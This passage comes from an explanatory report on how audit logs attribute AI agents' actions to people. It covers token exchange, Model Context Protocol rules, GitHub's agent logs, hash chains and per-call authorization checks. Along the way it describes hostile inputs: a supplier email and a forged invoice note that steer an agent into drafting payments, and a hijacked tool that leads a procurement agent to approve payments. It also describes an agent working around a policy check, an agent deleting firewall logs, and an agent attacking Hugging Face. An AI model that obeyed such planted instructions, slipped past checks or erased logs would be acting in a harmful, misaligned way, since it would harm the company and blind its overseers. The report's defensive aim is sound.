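| Which program sent it? | No | Yes, if only the agent uses the account | Yes, if only the agent uses the account |
| For whom? | Dana, by assumption | No | The chat log has the names but not which draft belongs to whom |
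| What caused the action? | No | No | Only if a log kept what the agent had read, and someone can match it to the draft |

Surapani and colleagues make a related distinction between two maps of an agent's work. One shows who passed authority to whom, and the other shows where each piece of text came from and where it could go. The answer to "For whom?" is on the authority map. When the agent follows instructions in a supplier's email, the email appears only on the text map, and the authority map still leads back to Dana because the agent was using her authority.

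The cause of an action is the hardest of the four to establish, even with good records. A log can show that the agent read the supplier's email two seconds before it drafted the payment, but not that the email caused the agent to draft it. An investigator could run the agent again without the email, but the model might not behave the same way twice.

Failed steps can matter too. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did its job normally or worked around a rule.

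### Measuring what a log can attribute

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log supports attribution. For each action, they define a responsibility chain from whatever carried it out back to the person or organisation that initiated it. If Dana asks the invoice agent to draft a payment, a simple chain is (invoice agent, Dana). They count how much of the chain the log reveals, starting from the agent's end and stopping at the first gap.

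- Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the log reveals the whole chain.
- Attribution chain depth is the average number of links it reveals.

Suppose the agent drafts 100 payments at Dana's request.

| What the log records | Attribution completeness | Attribution chain depth |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's login only | 0% | 0 |
| The service account only | 0% | 1 |
| The service account, plus Dana's name on 40 of the drafts | 40% | 1.4 |
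| The agent and Dana on every draft | 100% | 2 |

The top row has a depth of zero, even though Dana's name is in every entry, because the count starts with the program that acted and these entries don't show that there was one. The third row has a depth of 1.4, which is 70% of the maximum, even though the log entries for 60 of the 100 payments don't include the name of the person behind them.

Both measures compare the log with the true chain, so they suit tests in which the tester knows who asked for what. An investigator can't use them to determine whether a particular entry is complete. Nian and colleagues haven't yet applied their full set of measures to a single deployed system.

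Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can check the rule from the log. The result is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". Suppose the company's rule is that no agent may draft payments. If the log doesn't record which program acted, every draft under Dana's login is undecidable, and more entries of the same kind wouldn't change that. They concede that this "is not a deep result", but it means a company has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong, because no later analysis can recover information that nobody recorded and that left no other trace.

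Some information can survive outside the logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in the text each agent writes, so that someone with the right key can later work out which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test that removed every agent's identifier, it assigned only 22% to 24% correctly. The method also requires the company to have planted the patterns in advance, and it identifies the agent that wrote a passage, not the person the agent was working for. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence comes from a tool they built.

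### Missing records

A mixed log records an action but doesn't show which of the possible actors took it. A log that omits the action or its important details has a different fault, which needs a different repair.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read and summarise an organisation's files, had this second fault in 2025. According to *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a post by the security-training company Pistachio, Copilot sometimes read a file and reported its contents without the audit log showing this. heise online's *AI assistant* names Zack Korman as the discoverer and says the log entry was empty rather than missing. In either case, someone checking who had seen the file would have found nothing useful.

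When the log was working, it recorded Copilot's actions separately from its users' actions. Pistachio explains that when Copilot reads a file on someone's behalf, the log shows a special type of record, different from the record of a person opening the file directly. But the log had gaps, which could arise by accident as well as on purpose.

Korman reported the problem in early July 2025, and Microsoft scheduled a full fix for August 17. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but did not give it a public vulnerability number, saying customers didn't need to install anything. According to Pistachio, Microsoft said in a call on August 14 that it had no plans to tell customers. Pistachio objected that customers rely on these logs for investigations, lawsuits and legal compliance. Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw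 Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists the case as an AI incident but does not report any direct harm.

A fix like Microsoft's completes future records but doesn't fill the old gaps. A customer who didn't know about the flaw could search the log for early 2025, find no record of anyone opening a confidential file, and wrongly conclude that the file was safe. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot Studio also failed to record some administrators' changes to agents in 2025, and that part of the problem had returned and was still present in March 2026.

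An agent can also destroy records. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere in a company's file system. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. This is a confused deputy problem, and the deleted logs might have exposed it.

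A company can sometimes find a missing record by comparing two logs, such as when the file server's log shows that a file was read but the assistant's log has no matching entry. Mixed logs are harder to spot because no entry is missing, and every system may have recorded the account as Dana's.

### What goes wrong when the records are mixed

Security software often learns each account's normal activity and raises an alert when something unusual happens. An agent that works under a person's login changes what counts as normal. Suppose Dana used to draft about 20 payments a day, and the software raised an alert at 50. Her agent now drafts 200 on a busy day, so the company raises the limit to 300. A thief with Dana's token could then add 60 drafts without setting off an alert, although 60 alone would have exceeded the old limit. If the software could count Dana's clicks and the agent's calls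 separately, the company could keep the old limit for her clicks.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns about a related case, in which an attacker operates under a trusted agent's identity. Detection tools trained to recognise normal behaviour may not flag the attacker's activity until a clear anomaly appears.

Mixed records can also lead investigators to the wrong person. Even if the supplier's email caused the payment, the log names only Dana. Dana could also draft a fraudulent payment by hand and blame the agent, and the company could not disprove that claim from the log. The company couldn't hold anyone to account if it accepted this excuse, but always rejecting it would sometimes mean punishing an innocent employee.

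The company also has to decide what to shut off. Revoking Dana's token is the obvious first step, but its effect depends on what happened.

| What happened | Effect of revoking Dana's token | What else the company needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dana clicked | She has to log in again | Ask her about the payment |
| The agent did as she asked | The agent stops until she reconnects it | Decide whether agents should draft payments |
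| The agent followed a supplier's email | The agent stops, but may obey the email again once reconnected | Remove the email and check which other agents have read it |
| A thief used the token | The thief is locked out, unless the leak is still open | Find out how the token leaked |

Many organisations rely on blunt measures like this. In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), 49% of surveyed organisations said they would limit a misbehaving agent's access by disabling the identity it uses, 49% by revoking its active tokens, and 42% by shutting down the machine or environment it runs in. Only 33% would change its access rules in real time. If the identity belongs to Dana, disabling it stops her work as well. If it is a shared service account, every other program that uses it stops too, which gives the company a reason to hesitate while the damage continues.

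### The guidance from six national agencies

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies contains two hypothetical scenarios about logs, but no estimate of how often such events happen.

The first example returns to the procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output and accept its actions without checking them. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. The agencies call this a confused deputy. No alert goes off, and the audit logs "appear legitimate", which delays detection.

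The log entries in this scenario could all be true. The procurement agent did approve the payments, and its account did have permission. The reader's mistake is to assume that a trusted agent's approval reflects what the organisation wanted. Three weaknesses also reinforce one another here. The broad grant makes the payments possible, the confused deputy lets the attacker use that grant, and the mixed log gives the attacker time to do so.

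In the other scenario, no attacker is involved, but several agents working together to approve payments or update records produce a wrong result. One agent plans, another retrieves information and another carries out the actions. Each agent's log covers only its own small part of the decision, so the organisation struggles to find the component or design choice that caused the error, and may be unable to show that it followed the rules.

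The agencies recommend a unified log of everything that passes between agents, with a readable record of which tools they used and what information they retrieved. They also advise keeping agents in environments where they can't write to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. This advice addresses both scenarios, but the agencies acknowledge that complete logs become very big and the important entries are hard to find, because agents produce long chains of reasoning and large amounts of repetitive text. Nian and colleagues add that detailed records can conflict with privacy law, which requires organisations to limit the personal data they keep. For example, a company might have to store copies of people's emails to show what an agent had read before it acted.

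### How common are mixed logs?

The best-known figure is that 68% of organisations can't clearly distinguish AI agents' actions from people's. It comes from the same survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, that found widespread agreement that agents have too much access. The alliance questioned 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026). Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' identities and access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

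The headline overstates the result. Baron reports that 32% of respondents said they could distinguish an agent's actions from a person's "very clearly". The 68% is everyone else, including people who chose a milder answer and might be able to tell the two apart in most cases.

Survey respondents also reported how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts. The most common answer, at 52%, was an application or workload identity, which belongs to a program. Another 43% named shared or generic service accounts, 36% gave the agent its own identity, and 31% let it use a person's identity. Respondents could choose several answers, so adding the 43% and the 31% would not give the share of organisations with mixed logs. Many seem to have different arrangements for different agents. Baron attributes the difficulty of telling agents from people to these borrowed identities. That is plausible,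 given how logs work, but a survey of opinions at one moment can't establish it.

Of the same respondents, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator, although only 25% agreed strongly. This seems to conflict with their previous answer, but the two could both be true if tracing an action is possible but slow, for instance because it requires comparing several logs by hand. Respondents may also have been too confident. A separate survey by the alliance used a stricter question, and only 28% of respondents could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments, according to Strata Identity (2026). Strata Identity, another company that sells identity software, commissioned that survey (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

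A larger survey from October 2026 shows the same drop when the question is more exact. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 84% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Illumio published the research, which covered ten markets, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026). Illumio sells products that restrict which systems can reach each other, and it recommends such restrictions in response to the findings.

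All these figures are self-reported, and nobody checked the respondents' logs. The 68% figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points even if the 228 respondents were a random sample of organisations, and nothing suggests that they were. People with poor logs also may not know what they are missing. In the Illumio survey, 24% said that AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action in the past year, but an organisation that can't audit its agents might answer no because it never found out. The surveys are good evidence that many security staff doubt their records, but they don't show how many logs would fail a test like the one with Dana's four histories.

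### What existing rules require

Several rules already require organisations to connect actions with individuals, although they were written mostly with human users in mind. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to organisations that handle card payments, requires a unique ID for each user. It allows shared accounts only as an exception, and the organisation must still be able to attribute every action to an individual. In the United States, the security rule under the health-privacy law HIPAA requires a unique name or number to identify and track each user of systems that hold electronic health records. It also requires a way to record and examine activity in those systems.

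When an agent uses Dana's login, her unique ID no longer serves its purpose of showing who acted. The arrangement could still appear to meet such requirements, because her ID is in every entry. The failure is more visible with a shared service account, because no individual's ID is in the log.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but an agent that summarises invoices would probably fall outside these articles. Neither article sets a general requirement to record the person for whom an agent took each action, so a company could keep every log for six months and still be unable to separate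 Dana's four histories.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

### Is it wrong to log the user's name?

One could argue that the entry with Dana's name is correct in every case involving her agent. She chose to use it and gave it her login, so she should answer for what it does. A log that named only the agent would let people avoid responsibility by blaming their software. On this view, whether Dana or her agent took a particular action is her own business, and the log need not record it, just as it doesn't record whether she used a mouse or a keyboard.

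Organisations often disagree with the argument's assumption that the user is responsible. Asked who is held responsible for an agent's unintended action, only 6% of Baron's respondents named the user who had started it, while 28% named security or IT teams, 25% development teams, and 18% business or product owners. Another 15% were unsure. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that the business leader who approved the use of the agent should own the outcome. If the log records the agent's actions as Dana's, the company can't apply that policy because it can't tell which actions the policy covers.

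Holding a user responsible for an agent's action doesn't explain what caused it. A delivery company may have to pay for any accident its vans cause, but it still needs to know whether the driver fell asleep or the brakes failed. Otherwise, it might dismiss a good driver and keep using a van with faulty brakes. Similarly, even if Dana's employer holds her responsible for everything her agent does, it still has to find the supplier's email to prevent another such payment.

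Unlike a mouse or keyboard, an agent can read email and decide to draft a payment. Whether Dana or her agent drafted a payment often explains why it exists, whereas the input device used almost never does.

The company can decide who is responsible after an incident, and later change its mind, as long as the log records what happened. For example, a record that the agent drafted the payment under Dana's authority stays accurate whether the company holds Dana, Priya or the development team responsible. But nobody can work out the cause from a log that contains only the name of the person the company considers responsible.

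## Credentials and records that name both the person and the agent

The accounting system can log that the invoice agent drafted a payment under Dana's authority only if the request names both of them in a form the system can check. A note saying "requested by Dana" is not enough, because the agent could attach it to any request. RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for token exchange published by Jones and colleagues in 2020, provides a way to put both names into one credential.

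### Exchanging two tokens for one

The exchange goes through an authorization server, the part of the company's login system that issues tokens. It has four steps:

1. Dana logs in, and the program that runs the agent receives a token that identifies her. The agent also has a token of its own.
2. The program sends both to the authorization server, with Dana's token in a field called `subject_token` and the agent's in `actor_token`. It also names the system it wants to reach and the scope it needs.
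3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana. Her token can help by including a field called `may_act`, which names a party that is allowed to.
4. The server issues a new token for use with the accounting system.

The new token might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "accounting",
  "exp": 1796465100,
  "scope": "invoices.read payments.draft",
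  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the issuer, and `aud` (audience) identifies the system that should accept the token. The `exp` field gives the expiry time in seconds from the start of 1970. The most important fields here are `sub` (subject), which names the person the request is for, and `act` (actor), which names the program making it. Servers typically sign such tokens, so the agent can't alter either name. The accounting system therefore receives something close to the compound principal *Agent for Dana* from the 1990s research.

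The new tokens in Jones and colleagues' examples last a minute or an hour. A short life is important because the exchange creates no lasting link between the old tokens and the new one, so if the company cancels Dana's original token, the agent's may keep working until it expires.

The standard also lets the company decide whether tokens name the agent. The agent's own token is optional in a request, and a request without it can only produce an impersonation token, which names Dana alone. Even when the server receives both tokens, its policy determines whether the new one names both parties. A company could therefore use token exchange everywhere and still have logs that show only Dana.

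### Which of the four histories the new entry separates

RFC 8693 defines a token, not a log, so someone also has to configure the accounting system to write both names down. The line that the accountant found, `dana, draft_payment, success`, then becomes:

`dana, invoice-agent, draft_payment, success`

If Dana clicks the button herself, her token has no `act` field, and the log can say "no agent" instead.

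| What happened | Names in the new entry |
|---|---|
| Dana clicked | `dana, no agent` |
| The agent did as Dana asked | `dana, invoice-agent` |
| The agent followed a supplier's email | `dana, invoice-agent` |
| A thief used a copied token | `dana, no agent` if it was Dana's own token, `dana, invoice-agent` if it was the agent's |

With both names in the log, the accountant can tell Dana's click from her agent's action. But the entry would be the same, and both names correct, whether the agent drafted the payment because Dana asked or because it followed instructions in a supplier's email. The accountant therefore can't tell from the entry whether Dana wanted the payment.

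The thief is still hard to identify too, although a short-lived token leaves less time for misuse.

An entry marked "no agent" is reliable only if the agent cannot use Dana's own token at the accounting system. The program that runs the agent holds that token for the exchange. If the accounting system accepted the token directly, the program could skip the exchange and leave an entry identical to one produced by Dana's click. The examples from Jones and colleagues avoid this by naming the authorization server as the audience of the person's token, so other systems should refuse it.

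Some agents never request a token. South points out that agents that operate a browser or a computer screen bypass the access controls organisations built for programs. If an agent clicks "draft payment" in a browser where Dana has logged in, the accounting system receives the same request Dana would have sent.

### When one agent calls another

Suppose the invoice agent hands part of the job to a payments agent, which exchanges the token again. The new token can record both agents by placing one `act` field inside another:

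`"act": { "sub": "payments-agent", "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" } }`

The outermost name is the program acting now, and the names nested inside it are programs that acted earlier. Under the standard, the accounting system must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are "informational only". The company could therefore log that the invoice agent was involved, but a rule that blocked payments for that reason would violate the standard.

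*RFC 8693* does not protect the integrity of each delegation step individually, according to *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a note posted to the OAuth mailing list. Unless a system adds a signature for each step, a reader who uses the inner names only as information still has to trust that the server that issued the token recorded the sequence correctly.

Several proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, would fill these gaps. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the existing standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain. It defines six ways to do this, some of which show the recipient every actor, while others show only a few or only the current one. A related draft, *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS*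 (2026), specifies when a recipient may treat the inner names as authoritative. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that different kinds of OAuth token have no consistent way to represent an actor or its type.

All three are drafts, not IETF standards. The current version from Prasad and colleagues expires on December 17, 2026. The April versions of the other two expired on October 27 and November 1. Drafts often expire and return in a new version, but a company that builds on one may have to change its systems when the text changes.

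### Guidance from the OpenID Foundation and NIST

South's October 2025 recommendations for the OpenID Foundation conclude that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent stays within one organisation and the user waits for the result. These methods may fall short when an agent crosses between organisations, keeps working after the user has left, or applies several people's permissions at once. South also warns that vendors could each invent their own identity system for agents, leaving companies to maintain several security models with different weaknesses.

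NIST began work on the same problem in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to link agents to specific users and actions to the agents that took them. The paper consists mostly of questions, including how to make agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie an action to a person's authorization so that nobody can later deny it. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products.

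The comment period ended on April 2. NIST's cyber-security centre has since released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST staff have also begun a series of blog posts. Fisher (2026) argues for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026) set out design principles in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NIST's most finished recent document in this area is narrower in scope. It is a set of final guidelines, issued in September, on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). The guidelines are relevant to the thief in Dana's four histories but not to the supplier's email.

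### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, so its rules affect what a log can show. The current version, in the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), is dated July 28, 2026, and makes authorization optional. Tool servers that agents reach over the web should follow the protocol's OAuth rules if they support authorization. Servers that run on the user's machine and exchange messages directly with the agent's host should take their credentials "from the environment", meaning from settings on that machine, rather than follow those rules.

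The strictest rules for servers on the web concern which tokens they may accept. The agent's side must specify which server each token is for, and the server must reject any token issued for a different server. When the server calls another system, it must use a separate token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that the server "MUST NOT pass through the token it received".

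The rule is partly meant to keep logs reliable. Suppose a tool server sits between the invoice agent and the accounting system and forwards the agent's token unchanged. The accounting log may then show the wrong source for the request. The tool server may also be unable to tell its callers apart, because it can't necessarily read a token that another system issued. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* bans forwarding tokens this way partly because both problems make incidents harder to investigate.

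The ban prevents misleading log entries, but entries may still be incomplete. If the tool server's separate token belongs to a service account, the accounting log would name neither Dana nor her agent. Token exchange could fix this. As Jones and colleagues describe it, a server trades the token it received for a new one to use with a system behind it. The protocol doesn't require token exchange, and South found in 2025 that developers often wrote their own code for it. *Delegation Without Trust*, from a company that sells access controls for agents, concludes that the July rules provide no record of how authority passed between agents. It compared nine standards and techniques with eight security requirements and found that none met them all.

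Under the protocol, a server that refuses a request for lack of scope should state which scopes the request needs. The agent's side then requests a new token covering those scopes and everything it asked for before. This saves Dana from approving the same access repeatedly, but the token tends to accumulate permissions during a job, including some that only an earlier step required.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Must a request name both the person and the agent? |
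|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 | Published standard | No, the company's server decides |
| OAuth 2.1, on which the Model Context Protocol relies | IETF draft | No |
| Model Context Protocol authorization rules | Published specification, optional to use | No |
| Proposals for chains of actors | Individual IETF drafts | They would standardise how to do it |
| OpenID Foundation paper | Recommendations | It recommends this |
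| NIST concept paper | Draft that asks for comments | It asks how to achieve this |

### GitHub's records

Some companies already issue credentials or keep records that identify both the person and the agent, as Microsoft does with its Foundry tokens. GitHub, a service where developers store and review code, records both in its audit log for its own coding agent, which is also called Copilot. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes the main fields:

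- `action` says what the agent did, such as opening a pull request, which is a proposal to change some code.
- `actor_is_agent` is true for every event that an agent carried out.
- `user` names the person who initiated the event.
- `agent_session_id` identifies the agent session that produced the event, if there was one.

Unlike Dana's two-name entry, the session identifier lets an investigator find the session in which the agent worked. If the agent read a file containing a hidden instruction shortly before it changed the code, the session log might show that. This would suggest a cause but wouldn't prove it.

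GitHub also records both parties in the code's history. A commit is a saved set of changes. Each commit from the cloud version of Copilot lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* announced that these commits now include a permanent link to the session logs. A reviewer who finds a strange line of code can follow the link without first searching the audit log.

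GitHub shows enterprise owners only the last 180 days of agent activity, even for its own agent, so investigators need a saved copy of anything older.

The bigger gap is with agents that GitHub doesn't run. A developer can run a coding agent on a laptop and give it a personal access token, a key to the developer's own account. GitHub then receives the developer's credential and has no reliable way to tell that a program chose the action. This was a normal way to connect an agent in November 2025, when *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) examined the setup instructions for several official tool servers. The instructions called for a personal access token for GitHub, a service account token for Grafana and a secret key for Stripe. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 rules still direct local servers to get credentials from the user's machine.

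An entry with `actor_is_agent` set to true is therefore good evidence that an agent acted, but an entry without it is only weak evidence that a person did. A developer's team may have used local agents for most of its changes, and those changes could all look like human work in the log.

### Making a record usable as evidence

Names in one log don't help much if nobody can match that log with the others, as when three people messaged the agent in the same minute. The host solves this by creating a random identifier for Dana's request and attaching it to every resulting tool call. Each system records the identifier, so the accountant can search all the logs for it.

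The Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) fixes the names of the fields that carry such an identifier, including `traceparent`, so that software from different developers can match its records. The same revision removed the protocol's own session identifier (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), so a company that used it to group log entries needs a replacement.

An identifier like this links records but doesn't prove who sent a request. A faulty program could attach the identifier of Priya's request to work it did for Dana. The host should therefore set the identifier rather than letting the model write it, and the accounting system should still take the two names from the signed token.

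If an agent can edit its own log, the log is of little use after the agent has made a mistake or followed a hostile instruction. Oswal and Cadeddu extend this concern to the company that operates the agent, arguing that a log which one party writes, stores and displays is adequate for finding bugs but not for resolving a dispute about that party's behaviour. They also warn against taking the agent's name from a label that the agent adds to its request, because the agent could then choose whose name appears. The logging system should instead use the identity authenticated for the connection.

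A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that produce the same string. Each entry in the log gets a hash that depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Suppose the log has three entries: the invoice agent drafts payment 87 for Dana, the agent drafts payment 88 for Dana, and Priya approves payment 88. An auditor saves the last hash, h₃. Someone later replaces "invoice-agent" with "no agent" in the second entry. This changes h₂, which also changes h₃ because h₂ is part of its input. When the auditor recalculates the chain, the result doesn't match the saved hash. Deleting the second entry or swapping it with another would also change h₃.

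The saved copy is essential because someone who controls the whole log could edit the second entry and recalculate every hash after it, producing a new chain with no visible fault. Signing each entry helps only if that person doesn't also control the signing key. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose company sells a system that keeps such a ledger, acknowledge that an operator with access to both the log and the key could rewrite the history. Anyone with an earlier copy could detect the change but not prevent it.

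| Problem | Does the hash chain reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits, deletes or reorders old entries | Yes |
| Someone does this and recalculates all the later hashes | Only to a person who saved an earlier hash |
| An entry was false when the system wrote it | No |
| The system never recorded an action | No |

A hash chain can't detect a false entry, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If the agent used Dana's own login, the accounting system would write "no agent" from the start, and the chain would preserve the error. The chain also can't detect an entry that was never made. If the system never recorded the draft of payment 88, the chain would run from payment 87 to Priya's approval, and both hashes would be valid. A hash chain would not have revealed the gaps in Microsoft's Copilot log.

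An honest operator can also be wrong about whether a log is complete or whether anyone is checking it. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a field in their own exported records could wrongly indicate that nothing was missing. They changed it to read "false" whenever the system couldn't determine whether the records were complete. A program that was supposed to check their records verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready, because it counted the absence of errors as success. A periodic test with a deliberately altered entry would expose this kind of failure.

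Their design also slows requests down. Each new hash needs the previous one, so requests queue up if the agent has to wait for a signed entry before it acts. The system can instead let the agent act first and then sign the entry a moment later, but until it does, someone could alter the entry without detection. Their system runs only in a few private pilots, and they report no measurements of how well it works in practice.

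### Tracing an unknown agent

These measures all assume the organisation knows the agent or can at least control how it logs in. NIST's concept paper leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. If an unknown agent floods a company's support desk with messages, the company may have no account name to investigate.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 attack by an agent on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but couldn't tell from the traffic whose agent it was. OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own evaluations. The source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

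Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make this connection quickly. It relies on the fact that many agents send what they read to a model on a vendor's servers, where the vendor logs it under a customer's account. The procedure has four steps:

1. An authorized body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive signal where the agent will read it.
2. It notes the time and asks model vendors to search their logs for that signal within a narrow period.
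3. Each vendor searches its own logs, without showing other customers' conversations to the authorized body.
4. A vendor that finds matches produces a ranked list of sessions and accounts for review.

The simplest signal is an unusual piece of text, such as the made-up reference number RMA-7T4Q19 in a reply from the support desk. When the operator wasn't trying to avoid detection, the researchers recovered every code they placed in a conversation. Ordinary processing, such as a program summarising a web page, can still remove a code before the model sees it.

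When an operator might remove such codes, Chocron and colleagues use features of the content's meaning or style, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic. A single feature is too common to identify anyone, so the authorized body secretly picks several, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain enough of them. The table gives the results when nobody interfered with the signals.

| Where the agent encountered the signals | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
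|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Simulated hacking tasks | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

False matches are a serious problem at a large vendor. If 100,000 unrelated conversations were active during the search period, a rate of 1.5% would produce 1,500 false matches alongside the one real session. A stricter rule for conversations, requiring six of nine features, reduced the rate to 0.20%, or 200 false matches, but found only 79.0% of the marked sessions. Investigators would therefore need to narrow down the list of matches, since a vendor that suspended every account on it would mostly suspend innocent customers.

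With the settings in the table, detection in conversations also fell to 19.2% when an operator who knew which features the search might use deliberately resisted it, although detection stayed at 93.9% for web pages. The tests used artificial conversations, public web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises rather than a vendor's real logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

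The method can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computers. It also works only if the vendor is honest and keeps its logs, and if the signal can be placed where the agent will find it. Even a correct match identifies only an account. If a hostile web page hijacked the agent, the account belongs to another victim, and investigators still have to find the page. Chocron and colleagues recommend that vendors accept requests only from authorized parties, record them, and review each match before acting on it.

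### The privacy cost of detailed logs

The records that best explain an agent's behaviour also reveal the most about the people who use it. GitHub is previewing a feature that sends a company the text of users' requests to Copilot and Copilot's replies, in records of up to 1 MB that include the user's ID. An investigator could use this text to find the exact instruction that misled an agent, but an employer could also read everything a developer typed to Copilot, including questions they were embarrassed to ask a colleague. Tracing an agent's behaviour through its model vendor creates a similar record outside the company, because the vendor has to keep what customers' agents read and link it to the customers' accounts.

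To limit what tokens reveal, Jones and colleagues advise including only the minimum necessary data, which may mean identifying the user by a pseudonym. The accounting system could receive `user-4417` instead of `dana`, while a separate, better-protected system kept the list of real names. The accountant would need permission to look up Dana's name, but could still see that the same person was behind several payments. The draft from Prasad and colleagues offers a similar choice for chains of agents, since a company may not want every outside service to learn which internal programs handled a request.

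When an agent attempts an action that nobody has defined yet, Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses it and records the names of the values in the request, such as "recipient" and "amount", but not the values themselves, because nobody has decided which of them are safe to keep. Little is lost, since the action doesn't go ahead. Leaving out the values would be a much greater loss for a payment that goes through, because if a forged email changed a supplier's account number, that number is the main evidence.

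Hash chains make it harder to delete personal data. If the company has to remove an employee's email from the log, the deletion breaks the chain just as tampering would. One solution is to store the email separately and put only a hash of it, mixed with a secret random value, in the chain. The company can then delete the email and the random value without changing any entry, so the chain still passes its checks, but nobody can use it to establish what the email contained.

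## Checking each action before it runs

To stop a forged payment, a program has to check the agent's tool call after the model writes it and before the accounting system receives it, because even a complete, tamper-evident log only records the payment.

Companies usually limit an agent by choosing its tools. Dana's agent might have `read_invoice` and `draft_payment` but not `approve_payment`. It then can't approve payments, but it can still draft one to any supplier and account number, for any amount. Per-call authorization is a check that runs outside the model before each tool call and decides whether to allow that call, with those values, for that person. After auditing agent frameworks and finding that none of them does this by default, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a program called ScopeGate that does.

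### The ScopeGate procedure

Suppose Dana asks the agent to draft payments for her ten invoices. The company owes one supplier, Northgate Paper, $4,200, and a forged note attached to Northgate's invoice gives a new bank account. The agent calls `draft_payment` with Northgate's name, the forger's account number and the correct amount. ScopeGate asks these questions in order and stops at the first refusal:

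1. Does the company's policy list this tool? It lists `draft_payment`, so the check continues. A misspelled name, or a tool that the model had found for itself, would fail here.
2. Is every restricted value on its approved list? The company's list of supplier accounts doesn't include the forger's, so ScopeGate refuses the call and the accounting system never receives it.
3. If the tool moves money, is the amount a finite number between zero and the ceiling? With Northgate's real account number the call would get this far, and $4,200 would pass a ceiling of $5,000.
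4. If the tool needs protection against repeats, did the host supply a key that identifies the request? An accounting system that receives the same key twice can ignore the second call, so an agent stuck in a loop can't draft the payment five times.

ScopeGate allows the call only if it passes every step. Any error along the way counts as a refusal.

ScopeGate doesn't have to detect the forgery. It would refuse the same call if the model had misread a digit or if someone had tampered with the model. It would also refuse if Northgate really had changed banks, and someone would then have to phone Northgate and add the new account to the list.

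The published procedure checks each value against a separate list, so it would accept Northgate's name with another approved supplier's account number. To prevent this, a company would need a list of permitted pairs of names and account numbers.

### Why the model must not write the rules

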